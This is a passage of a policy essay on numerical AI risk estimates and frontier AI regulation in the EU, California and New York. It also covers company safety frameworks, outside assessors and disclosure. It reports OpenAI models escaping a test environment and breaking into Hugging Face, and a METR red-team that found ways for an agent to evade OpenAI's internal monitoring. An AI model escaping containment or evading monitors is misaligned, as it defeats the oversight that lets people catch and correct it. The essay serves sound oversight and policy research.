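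CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as comparing risk estimates with preset tiers. That comparison is awkward because a 1% chance of disaster is neither above nor below a tier defined by what a model can do. An estimate is more useful for another of the code's requirements. A company must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A company with a risk model could state such a condition precisely, for instance that attackers succeed more than 12% of the time.

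The code does require one forecast that people can check fairly soon. A company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, and it may give the estimate as a probability distribution. Its safety margin must also take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that kept reaching tiers earlier than it had forecast should therefore set a wider margin.

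### The American laws

California's SB 53 creates four main duties for certain developers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The office gets only a summary of those assessments, according to the legislature's digest of the bill, available on CalMatters. Companies must be open about how they define and assess their thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but they can describe the thresholds in words rather than numbers.

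The California and New York laws don't require a company to give a numerical probability of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a company reporting on a new model to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played in it. The company can do this in an ordinary system card. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

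Europe has much stronger enforcement powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

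New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The duty to publish a framework applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

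### What companies put in writing

Companies publish many test scores but very little about the probability of harm, beyond phrases such as Anthropic's "very low but not negligible". Most detailed figures on AI harm come from outside groups such as SaferAI, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute.

In December 2025, SaferAI staff scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The last column of this table shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

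| Part of the framework | What the criteria cover | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, searches for unknown ones, risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk a company will accept, and measurable thresholds based on it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and continuous monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, audit, board oversight, transparency | 20% | 75% |
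| **Overall** | | **18%** | **54%** |

Risk analysis has the lowest figure in the last column, so companies have the least to learn from one another in this area. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. SaferAI's staff suggest that companies can take governance practices from other industries, but that methods of analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

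These scores should be read with the scorers' views in mind. SaferAI campaigns for numerical estimates, and one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk-management proposal behind the criteria. Under that proposal, a company should state its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, so a company that prefers capability tiers loses marks. The study also measured only whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published new frameworks since the study.

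The European code recommends giving risk assessment to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four responsibilities: overseeing how risk is handled, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. In the 2025 scores, the median company got 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies got 0% for internal audit. At many companies, an estimate might therefore come from people who also want the product to ship.

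### Shading a number and dropping a tier

Suppose that a company's honest estimate is $1.5 billion of expected harm a year, against a limit of $1 billion. The estimate is the product of four factors, and the company lowers each by 10%:

$1.5 billion × 0.9⁴ = $0.98 billion

The model now passes. Experts disagree about most such factors by far more than 10%, so nobody could easily show that any one change was dishonest. The company could also leave out a scenario that raises the estimate, or keep using a benchmark that strong models have already solved. It could even change how it averages its experts' estimates, which alone cut expected harm from $337 million to $10 million in the earlier example of three experts.

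Companies can also weaken tiers. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, which anyone could discover by comparing two versions of the policy, as Anterola and colleagues did. It was much harder to tell what the removal meant, because the category had never had a threshold for a model to cross. Anthropic might have become more tolerant of cyber risk, or it might just have deleted an empty entry. Its later decision to keep Mythos Preview off general sale suggests that it still cared about the danger. If the old policy had set a limit of, say, a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, deleting that limit would clearly have loosened the policy.

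Different kinds of weakening need different evidence to expose them:

| What a company does | What an outsider needs in order to notice |
|---|---|
| Drops a tier or category | The old and new policies |
| Reads a threshold more leniently | The test results and reasoning behind earlier ratings |
| Lowers several inputs a little | Both sets of inputs and the formula |
| Leaves out a scenario | Somebody else's list of scenarios |
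| Reports the median instead of the mean | The whole distribution |

Dropping a tier is therefore easier to detect than nudging an estimate down when its inputs are secret. But once a company publishes its inputs, anyone can put last year's values back into the formula and see how much of a fall in estimated risk came from the new assumptions, which they can't do with a judgement that a model doesn't "significantly help" novices.

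SaferAI's staff found that some commitments had weakened between versions, and that without a record of changes it was hard to tell sensible revisions from backtracking. The European code requires every framework update to include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The changelog would show if a company had deleted a category, but it would show a skewed input to an estimate only if the company treated that input as part of the framework.

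California's law may also unintentionally discourage companies from making precise commitments. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although SaferAI's staff note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that promises to keep a probability below 1% can more easily break its promise, or at least be accused of breaking it, than one that promises to avoid "severe" risk, so its lawyers would probably advise against giving a number.

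### Khlaaf and West's objection

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to letting companies and their allies set these standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that a risk threshold represents how much harm a society is willing to bear, so setting one requires democratic deliberation. In their view, AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over the decision and skewed it by appealing to a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks.

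They call this "safety revisionism", meaning that technologists replace established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones, which speeds up the military use of AI but lowers safety and security standards. They expect a race to the bottom. They want AI models in defence and other safety-critical systems to meet the risk thresholds that already apply to such systems.

Much of this criticism applies to numerical estimates as well as to company tiers, since AI safety organisations produce many of the estimates. Expressing a company's limit as a number wouldn't make the choice of limit any more democratic. The remedy works best for AI models installed in aircraft or weapons, where engineers already have a standard to meet. It offers less guidance for a general-purpose chatbot that helps fraudsters, because no older industry has a threshold for that.

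### Checks from outside

Publishing the assumptions is the easiest check, but it helps only if companies publish comparable ones. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Companies are also less consistent in addressing special arrangements such as trusted-access programmes, which can greatly change the risk from the same model.

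Independent researchers could build their own risk models. Jan and Charbel argue in an Alignment Forum post that, because the European code demands state-of-the-art methods, it in theory obliges companies to use a better method if an outsider publishes one. But Jackson and colleagues found no consensus in the field, and until there is one, a company can defend almost any respectable method. Outsiders also lack some of the data they would need, such as how often criminals get through a company's identity checks.

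A regulator could go further and run its own risk model. It could use the same assumptions about attackers, baseline risk and damage for every company, and ask each one only for facts about its product, such as how many people have access and how often the safeguards fail. Differences between companies' results would reflect their products rather than their choice of experts, and the regulator could add up the results. But one bad assumption would distort every result, so outside researchers would still need to criticise the model.

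This work takes skilled staff. When the European code came out in 2025, the chairs of the group that drafted its safety chapter urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November 2026 whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

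Incident reports can test some of the inputs directly. Suppose a company assumes that one in 1,000 vetted users of its cyber tools is a criminal. With 10,000 users, it should expect about ten criminals. If it bans 40 in the first year, the true rate was at least four times its assumption, and the estimate of harm should rise accordingly.

Under the European code, a company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Reports should also include any relevant patterns, such as data on near misses. New York requires a report on a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

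These duties don't guarantee that a regulator is the first to hear of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The second question is also worth asking about any published estimate, because an estimate that never changes after an incident probably doesn't depend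 on evidence.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, companies began to let outside assessors work inside them for long periods. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

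METR had already used such access in a three-week test, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). The two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training, when the test began. An estimate of the risk of losing control of a model depends heavily on how often monitors catch misbehavior. If monitors catch 90% of attempts where they operate, but half of all attempts happen where they don't, they catch only 45% overall. Without such access, nobody outside OpenAI could have known to correct an estimate for the unmonitored runs.

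Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, which makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them. Assessors who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and may be reluctant to contradict an estimate if they could lose access to the next model by doing so.

The EU hasn't yet settled what embedded assessors should be allowed to see and publish. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 27, 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on questions such as who should grade the assessors, and whether individual assessors should rotate or wait before taking a job at the company they assessed. Another question is whether a report should indicate when a redaction affects its conclusions. Such a notice would matter a great deal for a numerical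 estimate, because a missing input can change the total severalfold.

The code already limits how long a company can delay the findings of one group of outsiders, the independent evaluators who test models after release. The limit is normally 30 business days, which is still more than half the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

### What has to stay secret

A full account of a risk estimate could help an attacker if it described an unrepaired software flaw, a way around a safety filter, or the laboratory step that stops most people who try to make a poison. Some inputs are trade secrets, and a government's knowledge of foreign hackers may be classified. Under the European code, the AI Office gets each company's full report on a model, except for any redactions required by national security law. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary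 to assess or reduce the risks.

New York allows companies to redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify the redactions and keep records. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so independent modellers can't use them to correct their figures. Other regulators might still see them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

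Redacting a formula is harder than redacting a paragraph. In the earlier ransomware example, 120 gangs made 25 attempts each, a successful attack did $0.55 million in damage, and the expected harm was $132 million. If a company published all of those figures but withheld the probability of success, anyone could recover it by division:

$132 million / (120 × 25 × $0.55 million) = 8%

To keep one sensitive factor secret, the company would have to withhold a second one or give only a rough range for the total. Either would make the estimate harder to check.

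Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different groups different levels of access. The public might see the total with its range and the main assumptions, while approved researchers would also see the separate factors and the regulator would see everything, including the dangerous details. The drawback is that most people would have to trust a small group with clearance. If that group approved a figure as badly wrong as NASA's one in 100,000, a member of the public with a better argument might never see the faulty input.
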